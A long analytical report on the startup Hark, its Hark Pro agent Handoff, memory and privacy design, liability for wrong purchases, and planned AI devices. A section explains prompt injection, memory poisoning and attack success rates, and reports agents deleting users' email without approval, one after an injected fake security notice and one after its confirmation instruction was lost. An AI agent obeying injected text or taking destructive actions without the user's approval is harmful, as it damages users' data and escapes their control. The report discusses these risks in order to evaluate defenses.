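The most useful review so far is Caplan's, published on 24 October, because it is based on using Hark Pro for real errands and compares it with other agents. Caplan named Hark one of three early favorites out of 12, along with Dots and the email agent Slashy. Caplan praised Hark's "standout design" and called it reliable for shopping and reservations.

In the most detailed example, Hark worked out a complicated travel itinerary and booked it on what Caplan considers the clunky website of Amtrak, the US passenger railway. The published Online-Mind2Web benchmark tasks stop before a purchase, and Handoff completed a booking that a customer wanted, which fills a small part of that gap in the evidence.

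Caplan also found Hark easy to set up. Caplan compares powerful tools such as Claude Code to manual cameras and agents like Hark to point-and-shoot ones, because these agents explain in plain language how to connect a calendar or an email account. Hark's suggestions depend on those connections.

The review is less encouraging about proactive help, which was Hark's main promise in March. Caplan's examples of agents acting without being asked all come from Hark's rivals. Dots used an old email to find an appointment missing from the calendar, and Thine reminded Caplan about an important email that Caplan had forgotten to send. Caplan also credits those two with reliably remembering past conversations. The examples for Hark are all errands. Caplan may have used Hark mainly for shopping and travel, so the review doesn't show that Hark's cards work badly, but there is still almost no independent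 evidence that its proactive features work.

Caplan calls these early impressions, formed less than three weeks after the app came out. Caplan doesn't say in the review how many errands Hark attempted or how many failed. The review's links to Slashy and Town include referral codes, which may give Caplan a reason to recommend them, but its links to Hark have no such codes.

Wong and Caplan both liked the look of the app, which is good evidence that hiring Chowdhury has helped, at least with its appearance. The evidence that the app is reliable is weaker. One reviewer's successful bookings are consistent with Handoff's high benchmark scores, but they don't establish how often Handoff fails for people with other errands and accounts.

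Hark does not appear to have published user numbers by early December, so it is unclear whether many people have kept using the app after trying it. Europe may be one place where Hark can find users while facing fewer large rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, reported in September that Google did not offer Gemini Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and Meta had started with the United States. But Hark also has regional restrictions on the memory that is supposed to make its assistant personal.

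## Memory, account access and their risks

Hark Pro needs information about its user and access to the user's accounts to do much more than an ordinary chatbot can. In its launch statement, Hark promised AI with "persistent memory," which can be built in several ways. The design affects how easily a user can correct a mistake or delete something private.

### Two ways to remember an aisle seat

If a user booking a trip tells Hark Pro that they always want an aisle seat, Hark could store this preference as a note or train it into the model.

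When memory is stored as notes, the model writes a short sentence after a conversation, such as "Prefers aisle seats on flights," and the software saves it in a database with the date. When the user next asks for a flight, the software looks for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input along with the request. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay the same for everyone.

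Finding the right note can be difficult. The software usually converts each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the request the same way and picks the notes with the closest lists. "Book me a flight to Boston" should bring up the note about the aisle seat, but "Get me to my sister's by Friday" may not, because it mentions neither flights nor seats. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a short profile of the user to every request.

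Notes cost little to send to the model. If 20 notes take up 300 tokens in total and the software sends them in each of the 20 rounds of a booking, they add 6,000 tokens, which cost 0.6 cents at $1 per million tokens.

The other method changes the weights for each user. The developer trains the model on examples that pair the user's flight requests with aisle seats, until the model picks an aisle seat without a note. Retraining a whole model for every customer would be far too expensive, so a company would probably use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights.

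For example, one table of weights in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full table. The company still has to train an add-on for each user, store it and load it whenever that user sends a request.

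| | Notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few hundred extra tokens per round | Training and storing an add-on for each user |
| Correcting the preference | Edit the note | Train again on new examples |
| Deleting the preference | Delete the note and any copies | Discard the add-on and train a new one without it |

Suppose the user later decides that they want a window seat on overnight flights. If the assistant stores preferences as notes, the user can read and change them in seconds. Correcting a preference trained into the model's weights is harder, because nobody can identify which weights hold it, and further training might make the model choose a window on every flight.

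One advantage of training is that it can capture habits that are hard to put into words. A model trained on hundreds of a user's emails might learn how differently the user writes to their boss and their brother, which a note like "formal at work" describes poorly.

Hark does not appear to have said which method it uses. Notes are much more likely, because they are cheaper and fit better with Hark's promise to let users delete their data at any time. Hark also restricts memory in some regions but offers an app that can do errands without it, which suggests that memory is a separate component.

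Deleting a saved note may not remove the assistant's access to the information in it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a user of such a system deletes only a saved note that they prefer aisle seats, the assistant may still find the preference in an old chat or an airline's confirmation email. Hark Pro also connects to email, so it could have the same problem.

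### How often memory fails

An assistant has to save a preference, find it later and apply it correctly, and it can fail at any step. Researchers have measured how well assistants do overall.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about information scattered through a user's past conversations with an assistant. Some questions require the assistant to combine several conversations or work out when something happened. Others test whether it uses the latest version of a fact that has changed, or says so when the user never mentioned the subject.

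GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it only the conversations that contained the answers, and about 61% when they placed those conversations in a history of about 115,000 tokens. They also tested ChatGPT's built-in memory on 97 questions. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered about 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model had the full text of the conversations. Each history in that trial had only a handful of conversations, so the memory software was losing information even in short histories.

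*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Hark promises, because it tests whether a model can use a changing user profile. The researchers simulated more than 180 histories of up to 60 conversations each, in which people's tastes and circumstances changed. The model had to pick which of four replies best suited the user. The leading models of early 2025 were right about half the time, against 25% for guessing. They were better at recalling a fact than at applying a changed preference to a new situation.

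Both results are old by AI standards. In early 2026 Mastra, which makes software for building agents, reported scoring almost 95% on *LongMemEval* with a newer model and a different way of organizing notes, so recalling facts from chats may no longer be the main obstacle. But an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions also has to decide which facts matter now, and a question-and-answer test doesn't measure that.

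Hark does not appear to have published a score on any memory test, in contrast to its detailed claims about browsing.

### What a user connects

Users can connect their email for the proactive cards. They can also connect existing accounts to Handoff's virtual computer, according to VentureBeat. The errands Hark advertises would involve accounts with shops, airlines and delivery services, as well as a home address and a means of payment.

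Email is probably the most sensitive of these. An inbox contains receipts, medical appointments and travel plans, and many websites let anyone who controls the inbox reset the user's password. An agent with full access to a user's email could therefore reach accounts that the user never connected to it.

An assistant's access also depends on the type of connection. When a user connects an email account through its provider, the provider usually gives the assistant a digital key that the user can cancel. The key can have limits, such as permission to read messages but not to send them. An agent that has signed in to a shop's website, however, can generally do whatever the customer can do there, including changing the delivery address. Vargas advised Mac users to look closely at the permissions they give Hark.

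Google's agent can instead work in the user's own browser, with the accounts already signed in there. Coimbra and Dsilva write in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that the agent can also use saved passwords with the user's permission.

Handoff's separate browser should expose less, because it starts with none of the user's logins. Someone who uses Handoff only to order dinner has no reason to sign in to a bank there. But the user has to trust Hark to protect the logins they add, which are on computers Hark controls. A break-in at Hark could affect many customers at once.

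### What Hark promises about data

Hark told Wong that it will never sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete their data at any time. These promises are good, but narrower than they may sound.

The biggest gap in the three promises is that a company can keep them all and still train its models on customers' requests. Mistral, a French AI company, for example, says it never sells the memories its assistant stores or uses them for advertising. But on its free plan and most of its paid ones, it may train its models on prompts that include those memories unless the user opts out. Only business customers on its Enterprise plan are opted out by default.

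Hark has a strong reason to want such data, because records of people completing tasks on websites are scarce and Hark Pro's users produce new ones every day. The record of an errand that a user corrected halfway through would be especially valuable, because it contains both the mistake and the correction.

Training would also complicate deletion. Hark can erase a note or a stored screenshot, but if it has already trained a shared model on data from the errand, the only certain way to remove that data's influence is to retrain the model without it. Companies rarely do this for one person. Methods exist for making a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is hard to verify that they have removed everything.

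The promise about advertisers doesn't stop Hark from passing data to other companies, and some tasks require it. A restaurant needs a name for a booking, and a courier needs an address. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini Spark may share a user's contact details, files and preferences with third parties while carrying out a task, including information the user might find sensitive. Hark can't delete the copies those businesses keep.

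A promise not to sell data would not by itself prevent Hark from giving some of it to Figure, whose robots already use Hark's voice service.

Hark's privacy policy and terms of service matter more than a short statement to a journalist because they set out the company's commitments. A cautious user can check them to see whether Hark trains on errands and connected email by default, how long it keeps recordings from the virtual computer, and whether "delete" covers backups. In August, VentureBeat noted that Hark had promised more details about security and privacy when the product came out.

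### Where memory is restricted

Vargas mentions "regional memory restrictions" in Hark Pro, which Hark does not appear to have explained publicly. Based on what Hark's larger rivals have done, the restrictions most likely apply in Europe.

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, but at first left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google excluded the same places from Gemini Spark, and Constantin reported that Google gave no reason. Google has since renamed the feature Gemini Tasks. In December it added 184 markets to the six countries where Tasks was already available, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026). Europe is still excluded, though a Google representative said the company was working on it.

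Data-protection law is a plausible explanation. The EU, the UK and Switzerland have broadly similar privacy laws, whereas the EU's AI and competition laws don't apply in the other two. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or sexuality. An assistant with access to someone's email will almost inevitably store some of this more sensitive information. A note about a nut allergy and a reminder about a cancer clinic appointment are both health data.

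The restrictions could hurt Hark more than they hurt Google. Europeans using Handoff without the memory would still get a capable browser agent, but they would have to repeat preferences, such as an aisle seat, every time.

### Prompt injection

A privacy policy doesn't protect users from prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page, email or document and an AI agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. For example, a hotel review might contain a passage telling AI agents to send personal details to another website.

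The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label which part came from the user and train the model to follow instructions only from that part, but this training creates a tendency that unusual enough text can still override. Ordinary software separates commands from data more firmly. For example, a properly programmed shop database doesn't run commands that a customer types in the address field.

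The programmer Simon Willison argues that the serious danger with AI assistants comes from combining private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out. Hark Pro has all three, since it can read a user's email, open web pages that anyone may have written, and fill in forms.

Proactive features add to the risk. An ordinary browser agent has to visit a malicious page to be attacked, usually during an errand the user requested. An assistant that checks new email for things to suggest will process a message from anyone who knows the user's address. Hark's cards reduce this risk because the user has to accept a suggestion before anything happens, but a well-written fake invoice could still produce a convincing card.

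Memory can make an attack last longer. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted source could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which then affected later conversations. In a shopping assistant, a false preference for one store, planted by a web page, could influence purchases for months after the user left the page.

### Measured attack rates

In August 2025, Anthropic tested an early version of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defenses and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a security notice led the undefended agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

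By November 2025, Anthropic had reduced the attack success rate to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5 and better safeguards. The attacking program could adapt its methods and try each scenario 100 times, so a single malicious page would presumably succeed less often. Newer models may be more resistant.

Even a low success rate for prompt injection attacks matters in a popular product. If 100,000 users' agents each load ten malicious pages a year and one attack in 1,000 succeeds, there will be 1,000 successful attacks a year. Anthropic said that a 1% success rate still represented meaningful risk, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

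Low attack success rates can also be misleading if the attackers in the test don't try hard enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

These figures do not apply directly to Handoff, which runs on a different model, and Hark does not appear to have published an attack rate for it. An agent that browses well is not necessarily secure, since a developer can train a capable agent with very few examples about safety, as Microsoft did with Fara1.5.

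### Limits outside the model

The most dependable defenses restrict what an agent can do even when an attack has manipulated its model. Software could prevent an agent that is booking a restaurant from opening the user's email. A single-use payment card, like Muse's, limits the loss to one purchase.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further with a system called CaMeL. One model plans the task using only the user's request, and another reads outside content but cannot take actions. If the user asks the system to send a document to the address in Bob's last email, the first model writes the plan and the second only extracts the address. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going anywhere the security rules forbid. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while guaranteeing that those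 rules were followed, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

A browser agent is harder to protect this way because each click depends on what is on the page. Handoff can't plan a whole purchase in advance if it hasn't loaded the checkout form. Hark could still apply such rules to the riskiest actions, such as sending email or entering a password on a new site.

The safeguard Hark has demonstrated, in the DoorDash order, is asking for the user's approval before payment. This protects the user's money fairly well if the confirmation clearly shows the item, price and address. It protects privacy less, because an agent could reveal personal information long before checkout.

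The reliability of an approval step also depends on how the developer builds it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. No attacker was involved. Yue later explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, which removed her instruction.

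If software outside the model had controlled the delete function, it could have blocked deletions until Yue clicked to approve them, no matter what was missing from the model's memory. It is unclear whether Handoff stops before a payment because the software forces it to or because the model was trained to. Hark also does not appear to have said whether users must approve other important actions, such as sending an email or canceling a booking, or whether an outside security firm has tested the app.

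### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

If Handoff books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong Friday, the airline can probably keep the money. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an automated program can form a contract for its user even if the user didn't review the deal.

The user's bank may not help much either. US law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorized charges, but a user who gave an agent permission to buy a ticket will struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorized. The user should have a stronger case if an attacker hijacked the agent and bought something the user never requested.

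Hark is the remaining party that could be held responsible, but software companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service, and a user who confirmed the payment had a chance to notice the wrong date. The approval step therefore protects Hark as well as its customers.

Few such cases have reached the courts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the ruling is little help in predicting whether Hark would have to pay for a mistake by Handoff, because Handoff acts for the buyer and Air Canada's chatbot acted for the seller.

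For now, cancellation rights may be more useful than a claim against Hark. US rules generally require airlines either to let customers cancel for free within 24 hours of booking, if the flight is at least a week away, or to hold the fare for 24 hours before payment. EU law gives consumers 14 days to return most goods they buy online, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. Users are much more likely to get their money back if they check the confirmation email the same day than if they discover a problem at the airport.

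## The planned devices and the record of AI gadgets

Hark wants its own devices partly because they could listen and look around in ways that Apple and Google don't allow phone apps to. It has promised this hardware since March but revealed very little about it. When Hark Pro came out in October, Wong reported that Hark wasn't ready to share anything about its hardware, and the company does not appear to have announced a device since.

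### What Hark has said about its devices

Adcock told Bloomberg that Hark was working on "a family of AI devices both for yourself and for the home." According to PYMNTS's *Hark Raises $700 Million For AI Hardware Development*, he added that they would be distinct from "existing handsets, wearables and smart glasses." That seems to leave few options for something a person carries all day, though a new kind of pin or earbud might count as distinct from "existing" wearables.

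The devices are meant to work over a cellular network without a phone. But in its August announcement with Nvidia, Hark said it would make its AI available through existing devices as well as its own hardware, so the app is probably not temporary.

Chowdhury has expressed doubts about pins and about wearables with cameras. At the launch, he said that technology shouldn't "create a barrier between our senses and the world around us," which sounds like an argument against glasses. But Hark has promised devices that can see. It could put cameras in devices that aren't worn, such as a home device or a handheld one, but this is only a guess.

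In May, The Next Web noted that Hark had not disclosed the form of its hardware, its price or where it would go on sale first. That is still true in early December, and Hark has given no release date more precise than "soon after" its software. It also hasn't said whether owners would need a separate data plan.

The first firm evidence of a device may come from the US Federal Communications Commission. Hark would need the commission's authorization to sell a product with a cellular radio. The commission publishes these approvals, though companies can keep photographs confidential for a time.

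### On the device or in the cloud?

Hark will have to decide how much of its AI runs on the device. The largest models need data-center chips, but SiliconANGLE warns that running everything in the cloud could become prohibitively expensive if many people buy the devices.

Suppose a device listens for 16 hours a day and sends all the audio to a model that turns each second into 25 tokens. That makes 1.44 million tokens a day. At 50 cents per million, the price Yutori charges for input, each user would cost Hark about $21.60 a month, more than the $20 Hark charges for its cheaper subscription. If people spoke for two of those hours and the device sent only that audio, the cost would fall to $2.70 a month.

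A modest video stream of 2 megabits per second adds up to 14.4 gigabytes over 16 hours, compared with about 0.17 gigabytes for speech compressed to 24 kilobits per second. A device with a camera would therefore have to select what to send, perhaps a single picture when the user asks about something.

Running a model on the device avoids these costs but takes memory. SiliconANGLE gives the example of Google's Gemma 3n, a 6-billion-parameter multimodal model for small devices. If developers compress each parameter to half a byte, the model takes up 3 gigabytes. A good phone can hold that, but many small gadgets can't. The Voice Preview Edition, a home voice device from Nabu Casa, has 8 megabytes of working memory, less than a three-hundredth of what the model needs. It relies on another computer or the cloud to process speech.

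Speed is also limited because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every token it produces. If the chip can read 50 gigabytes a second, a 3-gigabyte model produces at most about 17 tokens a second. Gemma 3n can be faster because it doesn't use all its parameters at once. Seventeen tokens a second is enough for speech, since people talk at about three or four tokens a second, but a small model would probably struggle to operate a website.

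Hark will most likely split the work. The device could detect speech and handle simple requests, while Handoff continues to do errands in the data center. That would be sensible but make the device less special. Pero (2026) argues in *Nothing’s First AI Gadget Needs to Break the Mold* that a separate gadget can be "fairly superficial" if the AI runs in the cloud or on a phone anyway.

### How long can a user wait?

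People expect replies in conversation almost at once. Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in 2009 and found that speakers left an average of about 0.2 seconds between a question and its answer.

AI can come close to this. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound directly, responded in 0.32 seconds on average. OpenAI's older voice mode, which used three models in sequence, took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds, depending on which model was in the middle.

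A device adds other delays. It first has to determine that the user has finished speaking, often by waiting for silence. If it waits half a second, the cellular connection adds 0.1 seconds and the model takes 0.3, the user hears a reply after 0.9 seconds. The wait for silence is the longest of these delays, but a device that waits less will interrupt people who pause to think. A weak signal could add much more delay, and the device can't use a phone or Wi-Fi instead if Hark wants it to work alone.

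Errands take even longer. Handoff took several minutes to order one sandwich, so a voice device would need to confirm the request quickly, let the user do something else and report back later. Reporting back is hard without a screen, because listening to the details of an order takes much longer than glancing at them.

### Battery and heat

A small device can't hold much energy. A smartwatch battery stores very roughly 1.2 watt-hours, so a device with a battery that size can average only 75 milliwatts if it has to last 16 hours. A cellular radio that transmits continuously might use about a watt and would drain the battery in little more than an hour. If it transmits 5% of the time, it averages 50 milliwatts, which leaves 25 milliwatts for the microphones, chip, speaker and any camera.

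A device that works without a phone therefore needs more power. Earbuds and most smart glasses use a short-range Bluetooth link, which takes far less, and the phone in the user's pocket does the rest of the work. Hark could use a bigger battery, but that would make the device heavier, and people may be less willing to carry it.

Nearly all of the power a device uses turns into heat. A phone can spread a few watts over a large surface, but a matchbox-sized device giving off the same heat would become uncomfortable against the skin.

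The home device should be much easier to build because it can draw power from the wall and nobody has to wear it. Nabu Casa's device, for example, uses a 10-watt supply (5 volts × 2 amps), more than 130 times the average power in the wearable example. Hark might therefore do well to start with the home, although it would then compete directly with cheap speakers from Amazon and Google.

### Microphones and cameras around other people

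A device that listens all day also picks up the speech of people who never agreed to Hark's terms of service. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins, privacy fears challenge tech’s next big* (2026) reports that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have led to privacy lawsuits and fears of secret recording. Several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted use of the glasses.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, finds it "very uncomfortable" to talk to someone wearing glasses with a camera, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him ‘very uncomfortable’*. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, is more optimistic. *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026) reports that he expects public opinion to settle what is acceptable. Attitudes may soften, as they did toward phones with cameras, but a phone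 is usually visible when someone takes a picture with it.

Recording audio also poses a legal problem. In California, where Hark is based, it is generally illegal to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. A device that turns speech into notes and deletes the sound may still raise legal questions, and the other people in the room can't easily check what it keeps.

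One answer is to make the device listen only when the user wants it to. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) explores an ear-worn assistant that people put on for a short period of focused work and then take off. The paper argues that always-available AI can conflict with how people work and socialize. A button or a clear recording light would serve a similar purpose.

This is harder for Hark than for a company that sells a voice recorder, because Hark has promised AI that operates "continuously" and anticipates what people need. To offer to book a table for Friday, a device would have to be on during lunch when its user and a friend agree to meet then, and the friend may object to it listening. Hark could avoid part of this conflict by basing suggestions on email and calendars, but its app can already use those without a new device.

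### Humane's AI Pin

Humane faced most of these problems in 2024. Its AI Pin attached to clothing with a magnet and had a camera, a microphone and its own cellular connection. A small laser projected text onto the user's palm in place of a screen. The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month.

Humane resembled Hark in several ways. Its founders, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, met at Apple, where Chaudhri spent about 22 years and worked on the iPhone and Apple Watch, according to Inverse's *Humane's Co-Founders Want to Cure Your Screen Addiction With an AI Gadget*. They wanted to make technology less visible and reduce people's dependence on screens. The company raised more than $230 million.

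Reviewers found the pin slow and often wrong. It overheated, its battery ran down quickly, and the projected text was hard to read in sunlight. Humane also told customers to stop using the charging case because its battery was a fire risk.

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. In August 2024, The Verge reported from internal sales data that Humane had shipped about 10,000 and that returns had exceeded new purchases since May. Customers still had only about 7,000 pins.

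In February 2025, HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. Humane's AI pins lost their connection to the company's servers at the end of that month, and most owners got no refund. Buyers of a Hark device would face the same risk if it depended entirely on Hark's data center.

### The Rabbit R1

The Rabbit R1 came out the same spring and was cheaper and simpler. It was a bright orange handheld device with a small screen, a scroll wheel and a camera, and it cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit said its "large action model" would operate apps and websites for the user, much as Handoff does now.

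At first the R1 worked with only four outside services, including Uber and DoorDash, and reviewers reported failed orders, wrong answers and poor battery life. People also got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to see why anyone needed the device. Nover wrote that critics had panned the pin and the R1, the first two big hardware launches since ChatGPT.

Rabbit sold about 100,000 devices, far more than Humane, probably because of its lower price. But many of them seem to have gone unused, as press reports in September 2024 put daily users at only about 5,000. Unlike Humane, Rabbit has continued to support its product with software updates, including a major new version, OS3, in September 2026.

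The R1's main failure is weaker evidence about Hark's chances than it might seem, because agents have improved so much. Handoff's test results suggest that Hark could deliver much of what Rabbit promised. However, better AI doesn't stop a device from overheating or give people a reason to carry it in addition to a phone.

### Hark's current rivals

Several larger or more experienced companies are planning AI devices of their own. This table compares some that are not yet on sale.

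| Company | Device | Expected | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hark | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Doughnut-shaped speaker without a screen | 2027 | $300 to $400, reportedly |
| Nothing | Palm-sized device without a screen | Reveal on 8 December 2026 | Unannounced |
| Apple | Smart glasses | Unannounced | Unannounced |
| SpaceX | Phone-like device, slimmer than an iPhone | Unannounced | Unannounced |

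OpenAI's speaker is the closest parallel to Hark's plans because it also combines an AI company's own models with the work of a former Apple designer, Jony Ive. *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?* (Barr, 2026) cites Bloomberg in describing a device about the size of a hockey puck, with moving parts that make it feel "alive". It may also have a camera, and people could use it on a desk or carry it around.

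OpenAI's schedule suggests how long Hark may need. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI bought Ive's company for $6.5 billion in 2025, about two years after Ive and Altman began working together. If the speaker arrives in 2027, it will have taken around four years. At that pace, Hark's first device would arrive in 2029, though Hark may have chosen a simpler device.

Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets, which OpenAI denies. Apple does not appear to have accused Hark of anything similar, but Hark has also hired designers and engineers from Apple and needs to be careful that they don't bring trade secrets with them.

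Nothing, a London phone maker, has a more modest aim. According to Shams (2026), in *Nothing's AI Device*, its chief executive, Carl Pei, presents its device as a work tool rather than a companion for everything. Siddiqui (2026), in *Nothing schedules next AI hardware announcement for December 8*, describes a leaked photo of a device with one button for recording and another labelled "TALK," and expects it to be a voice recorder that takes notes.

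Pei says the product "couldn't have been an app." Hark's devices should have to meet the same standard, especially since Hark has already released an app. *Nothing teases a mysterious 'AI-native product' launch for next month* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Pei also argues that businesses adopted computers and mobile devices before consumers did. Reuters found that some makers of AI devices are now gaining customers faster among businesses. This is a reason to doubt Hark's focus on personal life, although a recruiter or a salesperson might also pay for a device that does errands.

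Meta may be Hark's most dangerous rival because it already sells hardware. Curry reports that Meta has invested $3.5 billion in EssilorLuxottica, and in June it introduced glasses without the Ray-Ban name. In September, it announced a handheld device that runs its Muse agent, according to CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets, from "charms" to smart*. Muse costs the same as Hark Pro, so Meta will offer a very similar combination of agent and device.

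Google already sells a home speaker and is developing glasses software that other manufacturers can use. Apple reportedly put other wearables on hold to concentrate on its glasses. The journalist David Pierce sees a real chance that customers will have rejected smart glasses so completely by June 2027 that Apple never releases its own (Hackett, 2026, *I Like This Take on Apple’s Rumored Smart Glasses*). Such a rejection would support Hark's decision to look for a form other than glasses.

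Earbuds might already be the best form for an AI device. Loeffler (2026) argues in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* that they are the wearable best suited to a conversational assistant. Many people own a pair and are used to talking through them, and earbuds normally have no camera to worry others. If Loeffler is right, Apple has a large advantage with its AirPods. SpaceX, however, has shown investors an elaborate prototype that is close to a phone. Wright (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is Reportedly Showing Off an AI Device to Investors* that it will use Qualcomm processors, so Qualcomm, one of Hark's investors, will be supplying a competitor.

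### Could Hark do better than Humane?

Hark has about three times as much money as Humane raised, and it released its software before any hardware. Humane's customers discovered the weaknesses of its AI after paying $699. Hark can use its free app to learn which errands people want done and fix many of the failures before it sells a device. The device would be useful on the first day even if it only ran Handoff reliably.

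Hark also has experienced hardware engineers, who should help it avoid basic mistakes such as an unsafe charging case. But Humane had experienced people from Apple too, so an experienced team is not strong evidence that customers will want Hark's devices.

Distribution is a bigger weakness, because Apple, Google and Samsung can promote a new device to people who already use their phones. Hark's partnership with AT&T could help if AT&T sells the devices in its stores. Adcock hinted at this when he mentioned AT&T's "consumer scale" to ISE Magazine, but neither company has announced such a plan.

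If Hark made a profit of $100 on each device, it would have to sell seven million to earn back the $700 million from its Series A. That equals the number of smart glasses Meta sold in 2025 and is 70 times the number of R1s Rabbit sold. Subscription revenue would reduce the number of sales needed, but people can already subscribe to Hark Pro without buying a device.

Hark's hardest problem will be finding a task that its device does much better than a phone. Offering help at the right moment, based on what is happening around the user, could be that task, but it requires continuous listening, which many people dislike. Without continuous listening, Hark may be selling a second way to use an app that its customers already have on their phones.
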